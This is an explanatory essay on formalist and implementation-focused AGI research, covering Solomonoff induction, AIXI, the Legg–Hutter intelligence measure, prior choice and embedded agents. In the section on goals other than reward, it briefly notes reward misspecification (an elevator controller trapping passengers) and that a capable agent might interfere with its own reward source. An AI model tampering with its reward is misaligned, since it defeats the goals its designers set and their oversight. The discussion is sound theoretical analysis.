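# Formalist and implementation-focused approaches to artificial general intelligence research

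## The two ways of working and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only diagnoses disease. From about 2000 to 2012, a small community of researchers pursued AGI while most of their field worked on narrower problems. They disagreed about whether to start by proving what an intelligent machine could be or by building one.

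Formalists study general intelligence by defining it mathematically and proving theorems about it. The best known are Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Builders, such as Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, study it by writing a complete system, running it and revising it. The two groups disagree partly about what makes the problem hard. Formalists think that without an exact definition of intelligence, builders can't tell whether a new version of a system is more generally intelligent or just better at the tasks they tried. Builders think a definition that leaves out the shortage of time, memory and knowledge leaves out most of the problem, and that nobody will find out what else is missing until a system runs.

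### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers had argued over something similar a generation earlier. In the 1970s Roger Schank, who wrote language-understanding programs at Yale, began to speak of "neats" and "scruffies". Neats want things orderly and predictable, while scruffies accept that life is messy. Schank's collaborator, the psychologist Robert Abelson, used the terms in *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science* (1981) and credited them to an "unnamed but easily guessable colleague". Wardrip-Fruin (2008) identifies this colleague as Schank in *EP 4.4*, a history of the period.

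John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was the model neat. He hoped to reduce intelligent behavior to axioms of logic. According to the conference abstract *Pluralizing Logics*, neats tended to aim for soundness and completeness. A sound system derives only what follows from its premises, and a complete one derives everything that follows. Schank and Abelson wanted programs that could rephrase newspaper reports, make up stories and translate, so they supplied large amounts of hand-coded knowledge. A typical piece was the "script", a stereotyped sequence of events, such as a customer entering a restaurant, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

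Critics found the scruffy programs ad hoc. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early conversation program Eliza, complained that Schank had never shown his scheme to be more than a set of heuristics that happened to work on particular examples. Abelson conceded some of this, noting that a prankish programmer could have given one of the Yale programs a restaurant script in which the customer eats the check and hands the food to the cashier, and nothing in the program would have blocked it.

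Abelson's own earlier "ideology machine" had a subtler defect, in that it was less general than he claimed. He presented it as a model of political belief that could take the data of any ideology, but Wardrip-Fruin points out that its procedures assumed a world of good and bad actors, so no change of data could have turned its imitation of Barry Goldwater into one of Adlai Stevenson. Anyone who builds first risks making a system that seems general to them but works only for the example they had in mind.

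Abelson charged that the neats studied whatever was tractable and then took it for what was important. Anthropologists in the 1950s had found they could describe the kinship terms of many societies exactly with a handful of components, such as sex and generation, and they hoped to analyze culture and language in general the same way. Very little outside kinship terms and pronouns turned out to be so orderly. Abelson therefore preferred to begin scruffy and grow neater. He thought a researcher who cares most about formal tractability will take steps that are "small and timid".

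The division was partly geographical. In the newsgroup thread *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), the philosopher Aaron Sloman recalled that Stanford had leaned towards logic and general-purpose methods in the 1970s, while people at MIT held that such methods could not work without a lot of knowledge about each domain. He also gave exceptions. Schank had come to Yale from Stanford, and David Marr, at MIT, had tried to make the study of vision neat.

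Sloman also argued that any working intelligent system must be somewhat scruffy. Such a system has to act quickly, so it stores conclusions for later use. Some of them will be wrong, because the world changes and the system perceives only part of it. Searching a large store for contradictions is intractable, as is working out exactly what to undo when one turns up. Errors therefore accumulate, and the system can only patch them piecemeal. Sloman allowed one exception, the infinitely fast computer, which matters because the formalists' central results concern machines with unlimited computing power. A formalist can accept everything Sloman wrote about real machines and still want a clean theory of the ideal one. But Sloman's argument casts doubt on how much of that theory applies to real machines.

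Others hoped to combine the two styles. In *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nilsson (1983) argued that the field needed both. He wanted programs to hold their knowledge as declarative, logic-like statements, with special procedures and data structures attached for particular problems. Such a program could settle the statement "block A is heavier than block B" by calling a routine that compares two numbers, without deduction. Nilsson also proposed a project to develop a "computer individual" with a continuing existence in time, similar to what some AGI builders later attempted.

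In the 2003 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described AI's turn towards mathematical and statistical methods as "the victory of the neats", but they had withdrawn that verdict by the 2021 edition. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, rests on tidy mathematics, but getting a network to do a particular job takes repeated tuning and testing. Sloman had noticed the same split in the neural networks of the 1980s, which were neatly designed but behaved messily on hard problems. *The Future of AI* (2021) credits deep learning with reviving the old debate.

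Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, finds that researchers also used labels like these in argument, to set out the commitments behind an approach and to claim scientific legitimacy for some ways of designing programs rather than others. Histories that divide all researchers into two camps may therefore repeat what one side wanted people to believe about the other.

### How the AGI community formed

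By 2000 general intelligence had become an unfashionable goal. The founders of AI had wanted thinking machines, but the General Problem Solver of the early 1960s could solve only simple puzzles, and Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s missed its aims. Most researchers moved to specific problems where they could measure progress. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, complained that colleagues now treated work on general intelligence like work on a perpetual motion machine, although no known law of physics rules out general intelligence. They called mainstream work "narrow AI".

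The phrase "artificial general intelligence" had appeared by 1997, in a paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and security. It caught on later, when Legg suggested it to Goertzel as the title of a book. That book, a collection edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007. Goertzel also helped organize a workshop on the subject in 2006, and he and Wang edited a volume of papers from it the next year. A regular conference series began in 2008.

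Formal papers and system papers shared these volumes from the beginning. The Goertzel and Pennachin collection contains Hutter's chapter on AIXI, an ideal agent that plans to maximize expected reward, and Schmidhuber's on the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It also includes Wang's chapter on NARS, a reasoning system with its own logic of uncertainty, and a description of Novamente, the forerunner of Goertzel's OpenCog. Peter Voss and Hugo de Garis contributed designs based on neural networks. The editors imposed no common definition of intelligence and asked only that each author be clear about the one they were using. They added that, since the approaches contradicted one another, a good share of the contributors had to be wrong about something significant.

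A later collection, *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), has the same mixture. Hutter wrote on his theory again, and Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote on self-improvement by proof. Usef Faghihi and Stan Franklin turned theories of human cognition into the design of a computer system, and Kristinn Thórisson argued that a system should grow its own architecture from a "seed" that the designer provides. In the opening chapter, Wang and Goertzel wrote that some AGI research is based directly on theory, while other work is "centered on system-building, with theory taking a back burner". They argued that every project still rests on some idea of what intelligence is, and that engineering can rarely repair a mistake in that idea.

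These very different people shared an opposition to mainstream AI research. Wang and Goertzel argued that its growing number of theorems and experiments about narrow domains had produced no clear progress towards the original goal. They were replying to admirers who praised the mainstream for basing its claims on rigorous theorems or hard experimental evidence. Both sides of the AGI community treated intelligence as one problem to be tackled as a whole and without delay, but they disagreed about whether to start with a complete definition or a complete program.

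### Tendencies, not camps

"Formalist" and "builder" describe tendencies, and most of the people involved show both. The terms also don't correspond exactly to "neat" and "scruffy". NARS is a builder's project, a complete system that Wang has kept running and revising, but its design is very neat because it treats almost every mental process as reasoning in a single logic.

Schmidhuber also combined the two approaches, but he started from theory. Besides the Gödel machine, he developed OOPS, a program that searches for programs. As Pennachin and Goertzel describe it, OOPS assigns a probability to every possible program. At every step it picks one, favoring those that seem most valuable for the goal, and runs it for a single step before picking again. It tends to find short, effective programs early because no hopeless candidate can delay the search. It also saves its solutions to earlier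 tasks for reuse. OOPS solved the Towers of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Pennachin and Goertzel considered this a considerable achievement for an idea that came from abstract theory, but noted that many other methods solve the same puzzle and that OOPS was still a huge distance from human-level ability.

Legg moved between the two approaches. He worked at Webmind, a company Goertzel had co-founded to build a thinking machine, then wrote his doctoral thesis under Hutter, and in 2010 co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

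The builders also had theories and wanted more of them. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed the failure of the Fifth Generation project on "its pure engineering approach" and its lack of a theory of mind, a diagnosis one might have expected from a formalist. They judged Hutter's work highly significant because, if intelligence means maximizing some function of a system's behavior, his results reduce the problem of creating AGI to one of saving time and memory. A formalist could take this to answer the main question, but the two editors thought nearly all the work remained, since they doubted that results about massive computing resources had much bearing on practical systems.

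The builders disagree about whether AIXI, the formalists' ideal agent, is intelligent at all. Goertzel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and AIXI ranks at the top by that standard. Wang defines it as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By his standard AIXI has no intelligence, because it assumes infinite computing power and so never has to cope with insufficient resources. Pennachin and Goertzel tried to accommodate both definitions by adding a second notion, "efficient intelligence", which means achieving intelligence with severely limited resources. On their imaginary IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 on 5,000 machines has more intelligence, but less efficient intelligence, than one that scores 100 on a single machine. The proposal is sensible, but it does not settle which of the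 two quantities a science of general intelligence should study first.

### Computation, complexity and agents

The formalists' results depend on a few ideas from the theory of computation, which are easiest to explain using the machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. A very small one might add one to a number written as a row of 1s by moving right until it reaches a blank, writing a 1 there and stopping. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine and the machine's input. An ordinary computer running software is a universal machine, apart from its limited memory.

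Something is computable if some program can work it out and finish, even if the program would take too long to be practical. The thousandth digit of pi is computable. So is the best first move in chess, although the obvious program, which searches every possible game, would run for longer than anyone could wait.

Other questions are incomputable, meaning that no program answers them correctly in every case, however long it runs. Turing's example is whether a given program will ever halt. Suppose a program H could always determine this. One could then write a program D that takes any program as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do, so H is wrong about D and no such H can exist.

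Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information an object contains. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea in the 1960s. Fix a universal machine *U*. The complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* print it:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, but a program of a few hundred bits can print it, so its complexity is low. The shortest program that prints a record of two million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

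The choice of universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. If a 50,000-bit translator lets machine A run programs written for machine B, then a string's complexity on A is at most 50,000 bits more than its complexity on B. That difference hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than the complexity being measured.

Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits, and print it. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program so short can print, which is a contradiction. Running many programs in parallel and keeping the shortest that has printed the string so far gives an upper bound that approaches the true value. But there is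 no general way to rule out that a shorter program, still running, will eventually print the string.

These results describe the physical world only if the Church–Turing thesis holds, that is, if Turing machines can compute whatever any physical process can compute. Nearly all computer scientists believe the thesis. The physicist Roger Penrose is the best-known dissenter. Pennachin and Goertzel strongly doubt his view but grant that mathematics alone cannot rule it out.

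The last idea is the agent. At each step *t*, the agent chooses an action, and the environment then returns an observation and a numerical reward. Each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent's total reward measures how well it does.

A machine has two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 every time. The right button gives nothing for its first nine presses and 3 for every press after that. Over ten steps, pressing only left earns 10 and pressing only right earns 3. Over a hundred steps, the totals are 100 and 273. An agent that knows nothing about the machine in advance has to decide how long to keep trying a button that has given no reward, and the right answer depends on how many steps are left and which environments the agent considers likely.

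An environment can be a program, in which case it has its own Kolmogorov complexity. The two-button machine is a simple environment because a few lines of code describe it; a busy street would need a far longer program. Pennachin and Goertzel observe that much of the formalists' mathematics applies whatever the reward measures, provided that one takes intelligence to mean that a system maximizes some quantity while interacting with its surroundings. Someone who understands intelligence differently has no reason to accept the conclusions.

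## The formalist case: define the best possible agent first

A formalist wants to know what a perfectly intelligent machine would do before anyone tries to build an imperfect one. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) described this as a top-down approach, in which the researcher starts from one general principle, derives the agent that satisfies it, and then looks for practical programs that approximate that agent. He wrote that most computer scientists work bottom-up, improving existing algorithms and widening the range of problems they can handle. He hoped the two efforts would eventually meet in the middle.

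Hutter took game theory as his model. John von Neumann had worked out that a perfect player of a game like chess would follow every line of play to the end, assume that the opponent always finds the best reply, and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No computer can do this for chess, but chess programs approximate it by searching some lines to a limited depth and estimating the rest. Hutter wanted the equivalent of perfect play for intelligence in general.

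Hutter thought AI's key problem was that researchers did not agree on what intelligence is, which had led to "endless circular and often fruitless arguments". They could produce better programs every year without knowing whether they were getting closer to their goal. A formal definition would let them compare rival approaches and judge overall progress. Hutter pointed to sets, energy and temperature, which were all vague ideas until they were formally defined. In *Marcus Hutter*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he made a related complaint about the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human can't tell it from a person in conversation. He would be impressed by a machine that passed, but the test gives no guidance on how to build one. A mathematical definition gives researchers something to analyze, and perhaps a way to prove how far a system falls short.

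Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, made the same case about methods. He described most AI systems of the previous fifty years as "either very limited, or based on heuristics, or both". A general theory of prediction had existed since the 1960s, but most researchers associated it with impossible amounts of computation. They ignored it and turned to methods that lacked a strong foundation but seemed to work in limited settings. Many of those methods assume that what happens next depends only on the current input. Schmidhuber assumed only that the environment's responses follow some computable probability distribution. If that were false, he argued, nobody could formally describe the environment.

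Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), concerned the definition of intelligence. He and Hutter had informally defined it as a measure of an agent's ability to perform well in a wide range of environments. They left out memory, planning and creativity because they expected any agent that did well in enough environments to need these abilities.

Hutter granted that human intelligence is probably messy, but thought that ideally rational behavior need not be, so a formula might capture it. Simple rules can have complicated results. Repeating z → z² + c produces endlessly intricate fractals, and the variety of chemistry follows from a compact physical theory. These examples don't show that intelligence also follows from simple rules, and Hutter acknowledged that most of his claims about how the familiar traits of intelligence would emerge from his theory still lacked proofs.

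### Solomonoff induction

The first component of Hutter's agent is an ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Given the beginning of a sequence of bits, it assigns a probability to the next bit being a 1.

Solomonoff treated every program for a fixed universal machine as a possible explanation of the sequence. Each program *p* starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. As data arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

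Suppose there were only three programs:

| Length | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 111111… | 1/4, or 8/32 |
| 3 bits | 101010… | 1/8, or 4/32 |
| 5 bits | 110110… | 1/32 |

The first bit turns out to be a 1. All three programs print a 1 first, so their total weight is still 13/32. The 2-bit and 5-bit programs print another 1 next, and their combined weight is 9/32. The probability of a second 1 is therefore 9/13, or about 69%.

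The second bit is also a 1. This rules out the 3-bit program and leaves a total weight of 9/32. Only the 2-bit program prints a 1 as its third bit, so the probability of a third 1 is 8/9. If the third bit is a 0 instead, only the 5-bit program remains, and the predictor assigns probability 1 to every later bit of that program's output.

Solomonoff's general formula adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the data *x*:

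M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability of a 1 after *x* is M(x1) / M(x). In the example, M(11) / M(1) is 9/32 divided by 13/32, which gives 9/13 again.

The method combines two old pieces of advice. William of Ockham recommended the simplest explanation, and Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that fits. Solomonoff kept them all but gave the simpler ones more weight.

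This predictor learns quickly. Suppose some program of *K* bits generates the sequence, and the predictor always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^(−K), because the correct program is never discarded. The predictor therefore makes at most *K* mistakes, however long the sequence runs. In the example, if the 5-bit program is the correct one, the predictor makes one mistake, at the third bit.

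The full theory also covers noisy data, since a program can describe probabilities. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the probability the predictor gives to heads approaches 60% as it sees more tosses. Schmidhuber reports a bound that Hutter proved for this general case. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities has an expected loss of *L*, Solomonoff's predictor has an extra expected loss of at most the order of √L. If *L* is 10,000, the extra loss is at most of the order of 100.

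No program can carry out this procedure exactly. Some programs print the data so far and then keep running without printing anything more, and finding out whether they will ever print another bit requires solving Turing's halting problem.

### Adding actions: the AIXI equation

An agent also has to choose what to do, and a choice that has worked so far may stop working. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial *n* the left box contains 100*n* Swiss francs and the right box contains 2ⁿ. The left box is better for the first nine trials, but in the tenth it holds 1,000 francs and the right one 1,024. An agent that has worked out the rule behind the rewards will switch in time, but one that repeats whatever has paid best will miss the change.

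Hutter's AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning. At step *k*, in a life of *m* steps, it chooses its action as follows:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program *q* for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program that might be the agent's environment. The universal machine *U* runs *q* on the agent's actions *a* and returns observations *o* and rewards *r*. The condition on *q* keeps only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and would also produce the future under consideration. Adding up their weights shows how probable that future is.

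The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each Σ to its left averages over the environment's possible responses at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at a later step. The two alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the responses to the earlier ones. The "argmax" selects the present action that leads to the highest average total. The agent performs that action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats the calculation.

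AIXI uses von Neumann's method with one change. It averages over the world's possible replies, rather than assuming the reply will be the worst one for it, as a chess player does, because the world is not always an opponent.

A small example illustrates the equation. A machine has two buttons, and only two programs could describe it. In the first program, which is 2 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the second, which is 4 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 3. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent assigns the first a probability of 4/5 and the second 1/5.

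With one press remaining, the left button earns 1 and the right earns 3/5 on average, so the agent presses left. With two presses, trying the right button first earns 3/5 on average and also reveals which program is correct. The second press then earns 3 with probability 1/5 and 1 with probability 4/5, which averages 7/5. The total is 2, the same as for pressing left twice. With three presses, trying the right button first earns an average total of 3/5 + 7/5 + 7/5, or 3.4, compared with 3 for pressing left every time, so the agent explores. The calculation already includes the value of information, so Hutter did not have to add a rule about curiosity.

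The example also shows how much depends on the length of the agent's life. Hutter explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he could not simply make it infinite, because an immortal agent with no preference for earlier rewards could be lazy for as long as it liked and catch up later. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but this effectively limits how far ahead the agent looks, and for any such limit there is a problem that requires looking further. Hutter's alternative makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. Someone still has to choose the horizon and the universal machine *U*, although Hutter said in the same interview that AIXI has no parameters to control. The choice of *U* matters a great deal.

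### What AIXI is best at

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with more weight on simpler ones. Another agent can still earn more in a particular environment. In the button example, if the first program is correct, an agent that always presses left earns 3 in three presses, while AIXI earns only 2 because it uses one press to test the right button.

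For the same reason, a specialized learning method may beat AIXI on any particular benchmark. Genewein and colleagues, whose team at Google DeepMind includes Hutter and Legg, add that AIXI is a method of learning, so the fair comparison is with the procedure that trains a language model. To compare AIXI with a finished model, one would first have to give AIXI all of that model's training data.

Legg and Hutter turned this kind of average into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

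Υ(π) = Σ_{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ runs over all computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. The measure caps this total at 1 so that no single environment can dominate because its rewards are large.

The button example shows this on a small scale, if we ignore the cap and use the two program lengths as complexities. Over three presses, an agent that always presses left scores 1/4 × 3 + 1/16 × 3, or 15/16. An agent that always presses right scores 1/16 × 9, or 9/16. AIXI tries the right button first, keeps pressing it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to the left. It scores 1/4 × 2 + 1/16 × 9, or 17/16.

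AIXI also has the highest score in the full version. The proof uses a lottery that draws one environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and places the agent in it. An agent's expected reward in this lottery is the weighted sum of its expected rewards in the individual environments, which is its Legg–Hutter score. Hutter defined AIXI as the agent with the highest expected reward in this lottery, so no agent can have a higher score.

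The agent and the measure share the same weights, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem makes "the most intelligent agent" exact for anyone who accepts the measure, but it gives no independent reason to accept the measure.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every agent has this property, even one that does nothing, so it does not set AIXI apart. If a rival ever acts differently from a given agent, then some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent's action at the first difference, and 0 forever after any other action. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good in all of them.

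The same paper shows that an agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on this measure by following a table of AIXI's actions for a finite number of initial steps and any fixed behavior afterward. This holds if later rewards count for less and the table is long enough. A very high score therefore does not require anything resembling reasoning, although the theorem gives no way to fill in the table.

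### Nobody can run it

AIXI is incomputable because it uses Solomonoff's predictor, which is itself incomputable, and planning adds a second obstacle. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, there are 4⁵⁰ possible histories over fifty steps, or about 10³⁰. No computer could examine all of them, even if the predictions required no computation.

Hutter described AIXI on the Lex Fridman Podcast as "completely useless from a practical point of view" but also as a gold standard. A researcher facing a design choice can look at what AIXI does and find a feasible substitute. For example, they can replace Kolmogorov complexity with an ordinary compression program, or exhaustive planning with the kind of search that succeeded in Go. Hutter and others have built small approximations of AIXI this way.

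Schmidhuber agreed that AIXI clarifies the theoretical limits of learning from reward but is not practical, so he added the amount of computation required to the theory. His "speed prior" favors data that a program can generate quickly over data that has a short description but takes longer to generate, which makes the predictions computable to any desired accuracy. His design for a self-rewriting Gödel machine also accounts for limited resources.

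Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself for an engineer to build a modern combustion engine. They note that some algorithms approach AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

These replies rebut the complaint that AIXI is not a program, since a limit can be informative even if nobody reaches it. They don't answer Wang's objection that intelligence consists of coping with scarce time and knowledge. From his point of view, perfect chess play is a poor model for the science of intelligence because it removes the difficulty that makes intelligence necessary.

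### The choice of universal machine

Every weight in the theory depends on a program's length, which depends on the machine that runs the program. For prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run, because changing it adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes that Solomonoff's predictor can make. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the choice can matter enormously for agents. Hutter had written in 2012 that AIXI was "essentially uniquely defined", which suggests that he then expected the choice to matter little for agents too.

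For example, suppose that a different universal machine gives the button machine agent a third possible program, only 1 bit long, which describes a trap. The left button gives a reward of 1 until someone presses the right button, after which neither button ever gives a reward again. The trap has a weight of 1/2, while the two original programs still have 1/4 and 1/16, so the three probabilities are 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. With *m* presses remaining, staying with the left button earns *m*. Trying the right button earns (7m − 4)/13 on average, which is always less, so the agent never tries it, however many presses remain. It also cannot learn that the trap is imaginary, because all three programs predict the same rewards as long as it presses left.

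Leike and Hutter proved a general version of this result. They took an arbitrary computable way of behaving, the "dogma", and built a "dogmatic prior" that puts almost all its weight on an environment that acts normally until the agent departs from the dogma, then gives zero reward forever. AIXI with this prior follows the dogma as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. On a row of slot machines, it can stay with any machine that pays something, even if the next one pays far more. If the dogma is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will do the same and score worse than a random guesser.

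A second construction, the "indifference prior", makes AIXI's choices arbitrary. It applies to an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps, *m*. The altered machine reads the first *m* bits of every program as a key, and wherever the key has a 1, it reverses the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight. Averaged over the keys, the environment receives every possible series of actions equally often, whatever the agent does. Every action then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike's later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from taking any action.

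Solomonoff's predictor avoids these problems because its predictions do not affect the data it receives, so the data eventually contradict any wrong program. AIXI observes only the consequences of the actions it takes. It learns to predict those correctly, but it may never test its initial assumptions about actions it has not taken.

The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter showed that an AIXI built on one universal machine can score almost as low as possible when the measure uses another. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible on some universal machine.

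One objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translator to run on the new one, but this does not exclude the dogmatic machine. If the agent is to obey the dogma whenever it expects an average reward above 0.001, ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits. One could also require a short translator in the other direction, but then which machines count as natural depends on which machine is taken as ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting machine by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

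Another reply is to make the agent explore, as Tor Lattimore's variant BayesExp does. Its performance, averaged over time, approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine its designer chose. But it must sometimes take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into an inescapable trap where doing as well as possible is easy.

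Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest that it may help to train an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This is sensible engineering advice, but it replaces the theory's answer about where to begin with a judgment about which data are interesting.

Of the three main technical objections, this one most weakens the formalists' opening argument, which was that researchers need a definition to tell progress from activity. Two researchers who choose different universal machines can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and the theory does not determine who is right. Leike and Hutter themselves concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The definition is still useful to researchers who agree on a machine, and the others can use it to identify exactly what they disagree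 about.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI and its environment are defined as two separate machines that exchange messages, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. AIXI cannot represent a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. For the same reason, if two AIXI agents interacted, each would model the other using programs that could not be correct.

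Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, published a reply, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, in November 2025. Their agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each including the agent and its surroundings. It predicts its own next action the same way it predicts its next observation, and it learns about itself from what it does.

For this to work, the list of possible universes must include the real one, a condition that game theorists call a "grain of truth". This is hard to meet when several such agents interact, because each is predicting agents that are also predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues use a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the probable output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Turing's proof that no halting tester can exist used a program that does the opposite of what the tester predicts. A reflective oracle avoids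 this contradiction because it may answer questions about such programs at random, with suitable probabilities. With the oracle, the agents' list covers all computable universes and those containing agents of their own kind, and the agents' predictions of one another are consistent.

These agents also behave differently from AIXI. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a game in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The preference for short programs encourages this reasoning even when the agent does not know it faces a copy, because a universe with two similar agents takes fewer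 bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

Causal decision theorists would not accept this as rational, because they hold that a choice should depend only on what it brings about, and one copy's decision does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential view is the right one for agents that are part of their world. Their theory fills the formal gap in AIXI, but adopting it means taking a side in a long dispute about rational choice. The new agent is also still an ideal, since no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle.

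### Goals other than reward

AIXI maximizes a reward that comes from outside, so someone has to decide what to reward. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter gave the example of a program that controls an elevator. If its designers penalize only the time people spend waiting for the elevator, the program picks them up and never lets them out. If they also penalize the time spent inside, it may leave people on the top floor waiting forever, because fetching them isn't worth the delay to everyone else. A very capable agent might also interfere with the source of its reward.

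*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, December 2025) extends AIXI to goals other than maximizing reward. Its agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. Special cases include maximizing reward and the goal of Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which values whatever teaches it most about the world. The extension lets designers state a much wider range of goals, but does not help them decide which would be safe.

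Some goals have no best strategy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility almost exactly. They prove that an optimal strategy then exists.

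Formalists also had to decide how the agent should interpret programs that stop producing output. Many of the programs on AIXI's list predict only the first part of a history, and no algorithm can remove them all. Some researchers interpret the missing predictions as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose that one could equally treat them as ignorance about what comes next, and calculate the utility of the worst possible continuation.

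The two interpretations can lead to opposite decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each reward counts for half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always choosing action 1 is therefore worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes that the lowest possible reward, which is 1, continues forever, so always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and the agent should take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of the interaction tends to coincide with death, but they say their own proposal does not in itself justify assuming the worst.

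## The builders' case: make a whole system and learn from it

Wang and Goertzel both build complete systems, but for different reasons. Wang does so because his definition of intelligence applies only to systems that have too little knowledge and too few resources for their tasks. Goertzel thinks that the hard problems come from getting the parts of a mind to work together under such limits, and that researchers discover these problems only when they run a system.

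### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

In his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang derives three requirements from his definition. The system must be finite, with fixed memory and processing speed. It must work in real time, because a new task can arrive at any moment with any deadline. It must also be open, accepting whatever its input devices can register, even if the new information contradicts the old.

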